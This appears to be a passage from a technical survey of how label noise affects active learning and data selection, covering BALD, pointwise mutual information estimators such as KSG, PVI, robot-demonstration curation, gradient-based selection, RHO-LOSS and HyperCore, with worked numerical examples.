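Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested the idea behind BALD more directly. For a Bayesian model trained with log loss, BALD is the expected regret at an input, where regret is how much worse the current prediction is than the best possible one. The true regret is normally unknown, but they estimated it from datasets with several human labels per image and used the estimate to choose which images to label. On seven image datasets, covering subjects such as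 plankton and tree species, choosing by this estimate gave results from 7.4% worse than random choice to 1.4% better. Standard scores, such as the entropy of the same network's predictions, generally selected better images to label. On APPA-REAL, a set of faces with estimated ages, the regret estimate beat random choice by 2.8% or 7.5%, depending on the training labels.

A perfect estimate of how wrong the model is at an input therefore does not identify the best input to label, because that depends on how the label changes predictions elsewhere. This is the reason for using EPIG. The experiment does not refute BALD as a measure of information, however, because the measured regret includes errors from the network's design or training procedure that perhaps no label can fix.

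Even the stronger methods often gain little over random choice. When Hu and Mussmann compared ParBaLS with random choice and five heuristics, random choice was best or statistically indistinguishable from the best in 36% of cases. These comparisons should have suited active selection, because turning the image and text datasets into two-class problems made the positive class rare in most of them. ParBaLS was best or tied in 88% of cases, and choosing the least confident predictions was best or tied in 71%.

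## Scoring labelled examples by pointwise mutual information

PMI can expose wrong labels in a labelled pool because it compares how common a label is among similar inputs with how common it is in the whole dataset. If an image of a 7 is labelled "2" and few similar images are, its PMI is low. BALD and submodular scores on input features cannot expose wrong labels because they do not use the recorded labels.

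### Scores for correct and wrong labels

Suppose a dataset has ten equally common classes and every image shows its true class clearly. Annotators mislabel an image with probability ε, choosing each of the nine wrong labels equally often. Errors into and out of each class balance, so every label has probability p(y) = 0.1. For a given image, the correct label has probability p(y | x) = 1 − ε, and each wrong label has probability ε/9. Since PMI is ln [p(y | x) / p(y)], a correct label scores ln(10(1 − ε)) and a wrong one scores ln(10ε/9). The mutual information is the average of these two scores, weighted by 1 − ε and ε.

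| Noise rate ε | Correct label | Wrong label | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.30 | none | 2.30 |
| 0.05 | 2.25 | −2.89 | 1.99 |
| 0.2 | 2.08 | −1.50 | 1.36 |
| 0.5 | 1.61 | −0.59 | 0.51 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | −0.12 | 0.04 |

The gap in pointwise mutual information between correct and wrong labels shrinks from 5.1 nats at 5% label noise to 0.8 at 80%. At 90% it disappears, because all ten labels are then equally likely for every image.

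*Who Said What* (2017) uses the same calculation to estimate how much noisy labels are worth. As a rule of thumb, it values a noisy label at its mutual information divided by that of a clean one. At 80% noise, 60,000 handwritten digits should then be worth 60,000 × 0.044 / 2.3, or about 1,150 correctly labelled ones, and in the experiment about 1,000 gave similar results. A perfect filter would leave the 12,000 correct labels, which are worth about ten times as much as the full noisy set. At 20% noise, the same rule values the noisy set at about 35,500 clean labels, against 48,000 after perfect filtering. Filtering could therefore help most at high noise rates, where the scores of correct and wrong labels are closest together.

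Real errors are seldom uniform, since annotators tend to confuse particular classes. Suppose annotators always mislabel a given class as the same other class, and no two classes are mislabelled as the same one. A wrong label then scores ln(10ε), which is +0.69 at ε = 0.2, while a correct one still scores 2.08. A rule that drops examples with negative scores would keep every error. Ranking still works, because wrong labels score below correct ones as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. But deciding how many of the lowest-ranked examples to drop requires an estimate of the noise rate.

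### Estimating the score from neighbours

In practice p(y | x) is unknown, and since most images occur only once, an estimator has to use the labels of similar images. One option is to divide the feature space into bins and count the labels in each. Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, found no good general rule for bin size. With 10,000 points, the best size was about 100 points per bin for one artificial distribution and about 600 for another. The estimate is too high when the bins are too small and too low when they are too large.

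The KSG estimator, which Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger introduced in *Estimating Mutual Information*, adapts to the data by using nearest neighbours. For each of N points (x, y), it works as follows:

1. Find the distance to the point's k-th nearest neighbour, where the distance between two points is the larger of their distance in x and their distance in y.
2. Count the other points that are closer than this in x alone, n_x, and those that are closer in y alone, n_y.
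3. Compute the local term ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ψ(n_x + 1) − ψ(n_y + 1).

The digamma function ψ is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers and corrects for the randomness of small counts. The local term is therefore roughly ln [(k/N) / ((n_x/N)(n_y/N))], which has the same form as PMI. The average of the local terms estimates the mutual information. Because all three counts use the same distance, much of the error from uneven density cancels. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) notes that people usually set k between about 3 and 9 and that the choice rarely matters much.

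KSG assumes that both variables are continuous, but class labels have no natural distances. Ross adapts the method to this case. For each example, his estimator finds the k-th nearest neighbour with the same label, then counts the examples of any label up to and including that neighbour, m. If N_y examples have the label, the score is

ψ(N) − ψ(N_y) + ψ(k) − ψ(m).

Plain KSG gives the same result if the distance between different labels is larger than any relevant distance between features. Coding digit labels as the numbers 0 to 9 instead makes the estimator treat a 3 and a 4 as neighbours when some feature distances exceed 1.

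With 60,000 images, 6,000 per label and k = 3, an image gets the highest possible score, 2.30, if its three nearest neighbours all share its label. If the third neighbour with the same label is the sixth nearest overall, the score is 1.52. In the ideal case with 20% uniform errors, about 2.2% of the images around a mislabelled one share its wrong label, so the third of them is the 135th nearest on average. An image with m = 135 scores −1.68.

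The scores of many such images average −1.50, the ideal value, with a standard deviation of about 0.6. At noise rates of 20% and 50%, a correct label still outscores a wrong one at least 99% of the time, but at 80% it does so only about five times in six. A larger k reduces the spread but includes images that are less similar.

Exact duplicates cause another problem. *Estimating Mutual Information for Discrete-Continuous Mixtures* (Gao, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) shows that KSG is biased when some data points repeat, and that more data does not remove the bias. If an image occurs ten times with the same label, each copy has nine neighbours at distance zero, so the distance to its third neighbour is zero. The paper's estimator then replaces k with the number of neighbours at distance zero, which is nine here. Keeping k = 3 while counting all nine copies in the feature space would lower the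 image's score by about 1.2 nats.

### High-dimensional inputs

Nearest-neighbour estimators work worst on high-dimensional data, such as raw images. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, explain that the number of samples these estimators need can grow exponentially with the total dimension, and that they often break down beyond about ten dimensions. In a test with 500-dimensional variables, KSG gave between 0.7 and 1.9 nats where the true value was 2.8, and it did not converge even with 16,384 samples. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the practical limit at around 20 dimensions, and recommends estimators based on decision forests for categorical labels and high-dimensional inputs. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information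 Estimation* (2026) left KSG out of most of its synthetic tests because the distances took too long to compute.

The usual remedy is to compress the inputs first. A variational autoencoder is a network that learns to summarise each input in a few numbers and approximately reconstruct the input from them. It doesn't use the labels, so wrong labels cannot distort the summaries, but it may discard details that distinguish the classes. Abdelaleem and colleagues warn that compressing two variables separately can lose the information they share.

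Errors also arise when the features are good but the image is ambiguous. Suppose 30% of the images most similar to a badly written 4 are really 4s and 70% are 9s, with 20% uniform label noise. About 26% of these images are then labelled "4" and about 57% are labelled "9", so the correct label scores 0.94 and the wrong one scores 1.73. PMI measures how well a label fits its neighbourhood, so a low score is good evidence of a labelling error in a region with one class but poor evidence near a boundary between two.

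### A test on MNIST

Yang and Weng tested the approach on the 60,000 training images of MNIST. They compressed the images with a variational autoencoder, computed each example's local KSG term and trained a linear classifier (logistic regression) on the examples they kept. They randomly changed labels to incorrect classes at rates of 20%, 50% and 80%. They also show results for a 5% rate, at which mislabelled images consistently had negative scores, in agreement with the ideal value of −2.89.

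Their estimates of mutual information can also be compared with the ideal case, which sets an upper limit. If the label errors depend only on the true class, the features cannot carry more information about the recorded label than the true class does. At 20% noise the estimate was 1.22 nats and the limit was 1.36, a plausible gap because the autoencoder loses some information. At 50% noise the estimate was 0.53, slightly above the limit of 0.51. It would have been about 0.46 if the features had lost the same share of the information as at 20%.

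Random variation is an unlikely explanation if the estimate covers all 60,000 images, because the estimate's standard error would be only about 0.005. The estimator may be biased, particularly if it treats labels as numbers, and Yang and Weng do not say how they measure the distance between labels. Alternatively, the flipping procedure may have drawn the new label from all ten classes, so that a tenth of the flips changed nothing. The true noise rates would then be 18% and 45%.

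| Nominal noise rate | Estimate | Ceiling if every flip changes the label | Ceiling if a tenth of flips change nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.36 | 1.44 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.63 |

Under this assumption, both estimates are 85% of their ceilings, which would be a consistent loss. But Yang and Weng describe the flips as going to incorrect classes, and two numbers are not enough to settle the question.

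They then trained on the examples with the highest, middle or lowest scores, ranking either the whole dataset or each class separately. Training on the highest-scoring examples improved accuracy by up to 15% compared with a random subset, while training on the lowest-scoring ones reduced it sharply. Ranking within each class gave more stable results as the subset shrank, because it kept the classes balanced.

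The advantage of selection depended on the amount of noise. With few errors, a model trained on all the data was already accurate, and selection only matched it with fewer examples. A linear classifier is also probably less sensitive to random errors than a deep network, which can memorise individual labels. Yang and Weng use deep networks to justify filtering, but they did not train one as the classifier.

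Changing the images affected scores differently from changing the labels. Strong distortions that made digits hard to recognise lowered their scores, but heavy random pixel noise and mild rotations or rescaling left the scores stable. This stability is useful because developers often add such variations deliberately to make a model more robust, and a filter that removed them would undo that work. A low score does not show that a distorted image is harmful, because the model may need such examples if users will submit badly distorted digits.

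Yang and Weng acknowledge that they tested only MNIST and logistic regression, and they leave harder image sets, larger models and stronger baselines to future work. The most natural missing baseline is a simple vote among neighbours. With balanced classes, p(y) is the same for every label, so ranking by PMI is the same as ranking by p(y | x), the share of similar images that have the same label. The two rankings are also the same within any single class. Subtracting ln p(y) therefore does not change which examples either method selects, and the comparison with random selection cannot show that mutual information adds anything to the vote.

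### Rare classes

When classes are unequal in size, p(y) affects a global ranking. An example's PMI cannot exceed −ln p(y), so a clean example of a class with 1% of the labels scores up to 4.6, and one of a class with 50% scores at most 0.69. The highest-scoring examples will mostly come from rare classes, and some may have doubtful labels. If an image is labelled with the 1% class and only 3% of similar images share that label, it still scores ln(0.03/0.01) = 1.10, more than any example of the 50% class.

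Ranking each class separately avoids this, but keeping the same fraction of every class assumes that errors are equally common among all labels. Suppose 100 of 10,000 examples belong to a rare class and the other 9,900 to a common one, and annotators mislabel 5% of each class.

| True class | Recorded label | Examples | Ideal PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Rare | 95 | 2.78 |
| Common | Common | 9,405 | 0.01 |
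| Common | Rare | 495 | −0.17 |
| Rare | Common | 5 | −2.93 |

Of the 590 examples with the rare label, 495 (84%) are errors. Even if the ranking is perfect and the discarded half contains only errors, 200 of the 295 examples kept are errors, so 68% of the selected "rare" class are still common examples.

A zero threshold would remove all 500 errors in the ideal case, but the wrong rare labels score only 0.18 below the correct common ones, much less than the scatter of the estimates. With Ross's estimator and k = 3, a wrong rare label scores above zero about 36% of the time, so about 180 errors would remain alongside the 95 correct examples. With k = 30, about 90 would remain, although the estimator then needs a neighbourhood that includes about a third of all the rare images. For a dataset like this, having people check all 590 labels is probably better, and would cost $47 at the TikTok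 study's price of about eight cents per human label.

### Scores from a trained model

A trained classifier can replace nearest neighbours. In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) observe that Shannon's mutual information ignores how hard information is to use. For example, encrypting film reviews does not change the information they carry about whether each review is positive, but it makes that information much harder for a model to extract. V-information counts only what a given family of models, V, can use. *Data Checklist* (2024) adds that converting the inputs to better features can increase usable information but not Shannon information.

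The score for a single example is its pointwise V-information, or PVI:

PVI(x → y) = ln g′[x](y) − ln g[∅](y).

Here g′ is a model fine-tuned on the inputs and their labels, and g′[x](y) is the probability it gives to the recorded label. The second model, g, is fine-tuned on the same labels with empty inputs, so it learns only how common each label is. If both models matched the true probabilities, PVI would equal PMI.

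Ethayarajh and colleagues computed PVI with the language model BERT on three English datasets: SNLI and MultiNLI, which test whether one sentence follows from another, and CoLA, which tests whether a sentence is grammatical. Examples that BERT classified correctly scored 1.7 to 2.1 nats higher on average than those it got wrong. They found that some of the ten lowest-scoring CoLA examples had wrong labels. One of these, "Cynthia chewed.", scored −2.43 and was labelled ungrammatical, but "chew" does not always need an object.

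A negative PVI shows only that the model would have given the recorded label a higher probability without seeing the input. The label may be wrong, or it may be correct on an example that is hard for the model. The scores depend more on the choice of model for some datasets than for others. Correlations between different models' scores were above 0.80 on SNLI but between 0.40 and 0.65 on CoLA, where the models could extract less information and the scores were noisier.

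They scored examples that were not in the models' training data. Holding them out is essential for finding errors, because a network that has memorised a wrong label gives it a high probability. To clean a whole training set, a team could split it into five parts and score each part with a model trained on the other four. The score still depends on when training stops. After ten epochs on SNLI, V-information on the test set had fallen to its lowest point, while accuracy had declined only slightly.

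PVI avoids the problem of measuring distances in high dimensions because the model learns which features matter for the labels, but it learns them from the noisy labels. If annotators consistently label one kind of 7 as a 1, a flexible model will learn the mistake and give those labels high scores. An autoencoder learns its features without labels, so the mistake does not affect them. Scores computed from those features would still be high for the wrong labels, because most of a mislabelled image's neighbours would share its label.

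### Scoring whole robot demonstrations

Yang and Weng adapted their method from *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues, 2025), which developed it for robot demonstrations. In each demonstration, a person steers a robot through a task while it records its states (camera images and sensor readings) and the actions taken. The score estimates the mutual information between states and actions, H(A) − H(A | S). It is high when actions are varied overall but predictable from the state, which should make them easier for a model to imitate.

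One method for scoring robot demonstrations compresses states and short sequences of actions with separate variational autoencoders, computes the local terms of the KSG mutual information estimator, and averages them over each demonstration. Filtering out single low-scoring steps would be a mistake, because it could remove the moment when the gripper closes, which is hard to predict but essential to the task. In one dataset of good demonstrations, the scores were high while the robot moved freely and lowest while it grasped the object. Averaging over a demonstration also reduces the random scatter of the local terms. Methods that score images one at a time cannot reduce it this way.

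On most of the simulated and real datasets, DemInf separated demonstrations that human experts judged good from those they judged poor at least as well as the alternatives did. Neural estimators of mutual information did worse, especially with images and with few demonstrations. In simulation, robots trained on the filtered data succeeded over 10% more often than robots trained on all 300 demonstrations of moving a can. On a harder task, DemInf was the only method that improved on training with the full data.

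In real-world tests on two tasks, where half the demonstrations were deliberately poor, training on the half that DemInf selected always beat training on a random half. On one task, putting a pen in a cup, training on all the demonstrations was slightly better still. That small difference is uncertain because each comparison used only 15 trials, but it illustrates the distinction in *CuraEval* (2026) between detecting defective demonstrations and improving the trained robot. Poor demonstrations can still teach the model useful visual features.

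KSG can be inaccurate on robot demonstrations when the mutual information between state and action is high. *A Poisson Transition and Bias Law for KSG Mutual-Information Estimation* (Gorle and Weissman, 2026) shows that, for Gaussian variables in which one almost determines the other, the bias depends on n e^(−I), where n is the number of samples and I is the true mutual information. If this quantity stays constant as n grows, the random error disappears but the bias remains. With ten balanced labels, I is at most 2.3 nats, so 60,000 samples give a value of at least 6,000, and the bias should be small if the result carries over roughly to labels. I can be much larger for robot actions, because they are continuous and the state can nearly determine them. However, Hejna and colleagues need only the order of the scores, which would not change if the bias affected all demonstrations equally.

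They acknowledge that predictable behaviour is not always good behaviour. A robot's actions are very predictable during a long pause and can score highly, so they recommend removing pauses first and using only successful demonstrations. *CUPID* (2025) notes that the method works without running the trained robot but, so far, only for filtering existing demonstrations. Extending it to several tasks would raise the same problem as unequal classes, since a single ranking across tasks could keep only demonstrations of the easiest tasks.

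## How label errors affect selection by features, gradients and uncertainty

Unlike pointwise mutual information, the other criteria were not designed to find wrong labels. How errors affect them depends on whether they use an example's label before or after selecting it. Feature-based SMI and BALD use the label after selection, while SMI on the gradients of labelled data uses it before.

### Features and coverage

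If similarities come from features that a model learned without labels, the selection does not depend on the labels, so it cannot avoid examples with wrong ones. If annotators then mislabel the selected examples at random at a rate of ε = 0.2, a budget of 400 yields about 80 wrong labels (standard deviation 8), whichever SMI function chose the examples. The number will be higher if annotators make more mistakes on ambiguous images and the queries resemble those images.

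The damage from these errors depends on the function. Coverage-based functions gain little from a second example in a neighbourhood the subset already represents, so a wrong label may be the only label there. Suppose a two-class task has a pool of 400 groups of similar images. One label per group would leave 80 groups with only a wrong label. Three labels in each of 133 groups, combined by majority vote, would leave about 14 groups with the wrong answer, but the other 267 groups would have no label at all. The near-duplicates that GCMI selects therefore give some protection against errors but greatly reduce coverage.

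*Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall, 2025) adapts ProbCover, an active-learning method for small budgets, to label errors. ProbCover counts an image as covered if it lies within a fixed distance of a selected one, and repeatedly picks the image that covers the most uncovered ones. The adapted version, NAS, uses a filter to check the labels after each small batch. It then treats the area around any image with a suspicious label as still uncovered and picks another image from that area. It does not have the suspicious image relabelled, because the same annotator would probably repeat the mistake. The simplest filter trains linear classifiers on different parts of the labelled data and flags a label when fewer than half of the classifiers predict it.

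NAS was tested on CIFAR-100 and a 50-class subset of ImageNet with up to 80% wrong labels, and each run was repeated five times. Budgets were set by the expected number of correct labels, so two correct labels per class on CIFAR-100 at 50% noise required 400 labels. NAS usually improved on ProbCover, even when a perfect filter removed wrong labels before training for both methods, so the improvement does not come only from removing errors. The gap narrowed when both methods trained on the same number of examples.

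The advantage was small on CIFAR-100N, a version of CIFAR-100 with human labels, 40.2% of which are wrong. On Clothing1M the filter misjudged the noise rate, so Shafir and colleagues had to supply the known rate of 38%. Models trained on that dataset also did better when they used every label, including the suspicious ones.

Shafir and colleagues argue that human labelling errors cluster in particular regions. They trained a nearest-neighbour classifier to predict which CIFAR-100N labels were wrong, and it reached 65% accuracy on its training data, which they compare with 50% for guessing. But always predicting that the label is correct would score 59.8%, so this evidence is weak.

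### Gradients reverse when a label flips

Gradient-based selection on labelled data does use the recorded label. ORIENT, for example, compares the gradients of labelled source examples with those of labelled target examples. Consider a binary logistic model with features h, weights w and predicted probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h)) for class 1. The gradient of its cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights is

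(p − y) h.

The gradient is −(1 − p)h for label y = 1 and ph for y = 0. Flipping the label from 1 to 0 therefore reverses the gradient's direction and changes its length from 1 − p to p times the length of h, so a wrong label on an image that the model classifies confidently produces a long gradient.

Suppose a query and a candidate both belong to class 1, the model gives each a probability of 0.8, and their features are unit vectors with a similarity of 0.9.

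| Query label | Candidate label | Inner product of gradients | Cosine of gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 0.036 | 0.9 |
| Correct | Wrong | −0.144 | −0.9 |
| Wrong | Correct | −0.144 | −0.9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.576 | 0.9 |

Selection avoids the mislabelled candidate when the queries are correctly labelled, because its score is negative. A mislabelled query makes selection favour a mislabelled candidate. With inner products, it gives that candidate 16 times the score that a correct query gives a correct candidate.

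A few mislabelled queries can therefore outweigh many correct ones. Suppose all ten queries are like the one above, and GCMI adds up the inner products. With one wrong query, a correct candidate scores 0.18 and a mislabelled one −0.72. With two wrong queries, both score zero. With three, the correct candidate scores −0.18 and the mislabelled one 0.72. In general, the order reverses when the share of wrong queries exceeds 1 − p, which is only 5% for a model that is 95% confident. With cosines, the order reverses only when more than half the queries are wrong.

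Clipping negative similarities to zero, which is one way to restore the 63% guarantee, makes this worse because it removes the negative scores from correct queries that would have ruled out the mislabelled candidate. With one wrong query in ten, the mislabelled candidate then scores 0.576 and the correct one 0.324, so clipped inner products are a poor choice if the query labels may be wrong.

A wrong query can also influence selection through coverage. Suppose there are nine correct queries and one wrong one, with clipped cosines and η = 1. FLQMI first picks a correct candidate, which matches all nine correct queries. Another correct candidate would then add 0.9 to the objective, while a mislabelled one would add 1.8 because it also covers the wrong query, so FLQMI picks a mislabelled example second.

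If selection uses hypothesised labels for both the queries and the candidates, no recorded label enters the score. This removes both effects, but selection can no longer avoid wrong labels. Kothawade and colleagues use hypothesised labels only for the candidates, so a mislabelled query can still pull the selection towards similar images that the model assigns to the wrong class.

### Indirect evidence from GLISTER

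There seem to be no published experiments that corrupt the labels and measure how well SMI selection still works. *Fusing Conditional Submodular GAN and Programmatic Weak Supervision* (2023) uses a related method, in which a graph-cut function selects examples labeled by rough automatic rules, with a limit on the total entropy of their estimated labels. The limit keeps out examples with uncertain labels, but examples with confident wrong labels can still be selected.

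GLISTER chooses examples to lower the loss on a validation set. It provides the closest evidence because its one-step approximation is COM with η = 0 for some common losses. Killamsetty, Sivasubramanian and colleagues present it as a method for robust and efficient learning.

In *HyperCore*, Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues (2025) tested GLISTER and other methods on CIFAR-10 after randomly changing 10% of the training labels. The table gives the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on 20% of the data.

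| Method | Clean labels | 10% wrong | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLISTER | 77.2 | 40.2 | −37.0 |
| CRAIG | 78.1 | 39.2 | −38.9 |
| GRADMATCH | 78.1 | 37.7 | −40.4 |
| k-center greedy | 87.3 | 62.0 | −25.3 |
| Forgetting | 86.6 | 83.2 | −3.4 |
| HyperCore | 83.5 | 84.2 | +0.7 |
| All the data | 95.6 | 90.8 | −4.8 |

The three gradient methods lost 37 to 40 points, while training on all the data lost fewer than 5. An error rate of 10% in the subset could hardly cause such a drop, so these methods probably selected far more than their share of wrong labels. This is plausible because mislabelled examples have large, unusual gradients, which a method that matches or covers the gradients of a noisy dataset has to represent in the subset.

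GLISTER's result depends on whether its validation labels are correct, just as gradient-based SMI depends on its queries. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this family of methods can fail badly at a modest noise rate, but it does not show how SMI would perform with a small, carefully checked query set. It also has no result for random selection with wrong labels, the natural baseline.

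Using features instead of gradients does not guarantee robustness to label errors, as the loss for k-center greedy shows. This method repeatedly picks the example farthest from those already selected. A network trained on wrong labels may place mislabelled images at the edge of its feature space, where the method picks first.

Greedy selection can also do poorly when labels are noisy. *Probabilistic Bilevel Coreset Selection* (2023) compares a greedy method, which adds examples according to the retrained model's performance, with a method that samples many subsets before settling on one. Both used 100 held-out examples, ten per class. The greedy method began to fail badly as the noise rate rose, probably because it cannot undo a harmful early pick.

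### BALD with an annotator who flips labels

BALD can account for an unreliable annotator if the model includes the annotator's errors. With two classes and a flip rate of ε, a model that gives class 1 a probability of p should expect the annotator to answer "class 1" with probability

p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε.

The earlier example had two equally likely models, one predicting a 0.9 chance of a cat and the other 0.1. The table shows how BALD changes as the annotator becomes less reliable. The last column is the probability of the first model after the annotator answers "cat".

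| Flip rate ε | Chance of the answer "cat" under each model | BALD (nats) | First model after "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.368 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 and 0.18 | 0.222 | 82% |
| 0.2 | 0.74 and 0.26 | 0.120 | 74% |
| 0.4 | 0.58 and 0.42 | 0.013 | 58% |

A learner that ignores the errors estimates this question's value as 0.368 nats at every flip rate, which is three times the correct value at ε = 0.2 and 29 times at ε = 0.4. It also updates too strongly on the answer, raising the first model's probability to 90% at both rates.

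Ignoring label errors overvalues every question, but by different proportions, so it can change which images are selected. Suppose the two models give image a probabilities of 1.0 and 0.9, and image b probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38. With a reliable annotator, a scores 0.036 and b scores 0.029. At ε = 0.2, a scores 0.003 and b scores 0.010, so b now ranks higher. The models disagree about image a only on whether a rare answer is possible, and the annotator's errors can produce that answer whichever model is right.

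This correction requires an estimate of the error rate. *Robust Active Learning for Few-Shot Example Selection in Text-to-SQL* tests a version that gives each question its own noise variance in the Gaussian-process formula, so noisier questions count for less. A language model answered each of 150 sample questions five times, and the more its answers to a question varied, the higher that question's estimated noise variance.

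The selected examples outperformed random selection on both a company's supply-chain questions and the public BIRD benchmark. Control experiments showed that the improvement came from dividing the pool into domains and spreading the selection across them. A random draw within each domain did as well as the full method when evaluated against the reference answers, and weighting by noise made no measurable difference. However, the noise estimate measured the language model's inconsistency rather than the experts' error rate, so a direct estimate of the experts' errors might be more useful.

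EPIG avoids the irrelevant inputs that can mislead BALD, but it still has to model annotator errors separately.

### Active learning with wrong labels

Uncertain examples usually lie near a decision boundary, where one wrong label can move the boundary a long way. Al Forhad and Shi (2026) found in *Deep Active Re-Labeling* that active learning beat random selection when labels were clean but could do worse than random at a moderate noise rate.

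In *Balancing Accuracy, Calibration, and Efficiency in Active Learning with Vision Transformers*, Mots'oehli, Mogale and Baek (2025) found almost no difference between random selection and either entropy sampling or GCI_ViTAL, a method designed for noisy labels. They fine-tuned seven pretrained image models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, starting with 1,024 correct labels and adding 2,048 per round. The added labels had uniform error rates from 0 to 90%.

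With 13% of the data labelled, entropy sampling was better than random selection in 10 of the 20 combinations of dataset and noise rate, worse in 9 and equal in one. The difference was below 0.6 points in 19 of the 20. GCI_ViTAL was better than random selection in 15 combinations, but always by less than one point. The largest gain at noise rates between 30% and 60% was 0.57 points, though Mots'oehli and colleagues describe the gains at moderate noise as meaningful.

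Selection also tended to make the models' probabilities less reliable. On CIFAR-10, GCI_ViTAL had a worse Brier score than random selection at all ten noise rates, and entropy sampling had a worse one at nine. The Brier score measures the squared error of predicted probabilities.

The choice of model mattered much more. On CIFAR-100 with clean labels, average accuracy ranged from 59.8% to 76.5% across the seven models. The best model's average accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 94.6% to 91.8% when half of the added labels were wrong. Pretraining probably explains much of the disagreement with Al Forhad and Shi, whose models reached at most 47% on CIFAR-10, because a model that already has good features depends less on any single label.

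### Re-labelling

Al Forhad and Shi spend 20% of the labelling budget on having the same annotator relabel some examples. Suppose the annotator makes independent mistakes 30% of the time, and the new label replaces the old one. Relabelling randomly chosen examples then leaves the error rate unchanged on average, because the new labels are wrong as often as the old ones. Relabelling reduces errors on average only if more than 30% of the chosen examples were mislabelled.

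The theoretical argument that repeated re-labelling guarantees fewer errors relies on a Poisson formula for the number of wrong answers to one example. The formula doesn't support that conclusion, because an example that gets three labels and keeps only the last is still wrong 30% of the time. Re-labelling reduces errors if something identifies the likely errors or if the learner combines several answers.

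The method tries to identify wrong labels by training a maximum-margin classifier on the network's features and looking for examples that lie close to the boundary or disagree with similar examples. At a noise rate of 30%, late in training on MNIST, it had found 43% of the wrong labels and corrected 39%, while random re-labelling had found 16% and corrected 11%. The table compares the test accuracy of the two methods at that stage.

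| Dataset | Random re-labelling | Targeted re-labelling |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 88% | 95% |
| FashionMNIST | 69% | 74% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43% | 47% |

In another test on MNIST, the annotator's wrong labels were always a particular similar digit, such as 1 for a 7. After 50 rounds, spending the whole budget on new labels gave 70.1% accuracy, random re-labelling 74.2% and targeted re-labelling 84.9%. ActiveLab, an existing method for choosing which examples to label or re-label, reached 83.7% and had been ahead at rounds 25 and 35. Accuracy with random re-labelling fell by three points between rounds 35 and 50, so the final 1.2-point gap between the two best methods is too small to show which is better. The benefit of targeting likely errors is much clearer than this method's advantage over ActiveLab.

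### Wrong labels and rare classes together

DIRECT, a 2023 method by Nuggehalli and colleagues, is designed for pools with both label noise and class imbalance. For each class, it orders the examples by the model's score for that class, searches for the cut-off that best separates the class from the rest, and requests labels near it. For a rare class this cut-off may be far from a probability of 0.5, where ordinary uncertainty sampling would request labels.

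Searching for a cut-off also gives some protection against label errors. If the algorithm counts how many labels fall on the wrong side of each possible cut-off, one flipped label changes each count by only one. But a simple binary search could permanently rule out the correct cut-off after a single wrong label.

Shafir and colleagues note that DIRECT suits large budgets and strong imbalance, with the smallest class about a tenth the size of the largest. They compared it with ProbCover and NAS at small budgets on CIFAR-100, which is balanced. They did not consider this a fair test and left it out of their main results. The comparison gives little evidence of how DIRECT performs in the situations it is intended for.

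### Subtracting the loss of a held-out model

Choosing the examples with the highest training loss would pick many mislabeled ones, because a model gives wrong labels low probabilities. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (2022) introduces RHO-LOSS (reducible holdout loss), which subtracts the part of the loss that more training is not expected to remove.

The derivation, which *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* (2023) summarises, asks how much a labelled example (x, y) would improve predictions of held-out labels. Let D be the training data so far and H the held-out data, and let L[y | x; D] = −ln p(y | x, D) be the loss of a model trained on D. By Bayes' rule, the increase in the log-probability of the held-out labels is

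L[y | x; D] − L[y | x; D, H].

This is the pointwise mutual information between the candidate's label and the held-out labels, given D. It resembles EPIG but uses the recorded label instead of averaging over possible ones. Retraining a model on D and H at every step would take too much computation, so the method replaces the second term with L[y | x; H], the loss of a model trained once on the held-out data alone.

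The probabilities in this invented example are those that each model gives to the recorded label.

| Example | Current model | Held-out model | Training loss | RHO-LOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already learned | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Correct but not yet learned | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.61 | 1.39 |
| Wrong label | 0.05 | 0.02 | 3.00 | −0.92 |

Selection by training loss would pick the wrong label first, while RHO-LOSS picks the correct example that the model has yet to learn.

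The score depends on the quality of the held-out model. Random errors in the held-out labels mostly make that model less confident. But it learns consistent errors, as the models behind PVI do, so examples with the same errors can get high scores. The held-out model also has a high loss on correct examples of a kind missing from the held-out data, so the method will probably not select them.

On Clothing1M, *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* reports that RHO-LOSS needed 18 times fewer training steps than uniform sampling and reached a final accuracy two points higher. This is strong evidence that the method helps with noisy web data, but computation falls by a smaller factor than the number of steps, because the current model also has to score a larger batch of candidates at each step.

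*No Train No Gain* (2023) retested RHO-LOSS for pretraining language models with a fixed amount of computing time. The budget excluded the six hours spent training the held-out model, because developers could reuse that model many times. The gains still disappeared when the baseline's learning rate decayed fully within the same budget. The retest used ordinary text without deliberately wrong labels, so it does not contradict the result on Clothing1M, but it does show that RHO-LOSS is not a general way to speed up training.

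### Coresets designed for wrong labels

HyperCore, Moser and colleagues' method, selects a coreset (a small subset meant to replace the full training set) without using mutual information. For each class, it trains a small network that maps examples with that label close to a fixed point and all other examples far from it. A dog labelled "cat" should end up far from the point for cats. The method keeps examples within a cutoff distance of the point. It chooses the cutoff that maximises the share of the class's own examples inside it minus the share of other examples inside it. Users do not have to set the subset size or estimate the noise rate.

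| Wrong labels in CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, HyperCore | Data removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.6 | 95.6 | 0.6% |
| 10% | 90.8 | 94.8 | 16.4% |
| 20% | 87.5 | 93.5 | 29.4% |
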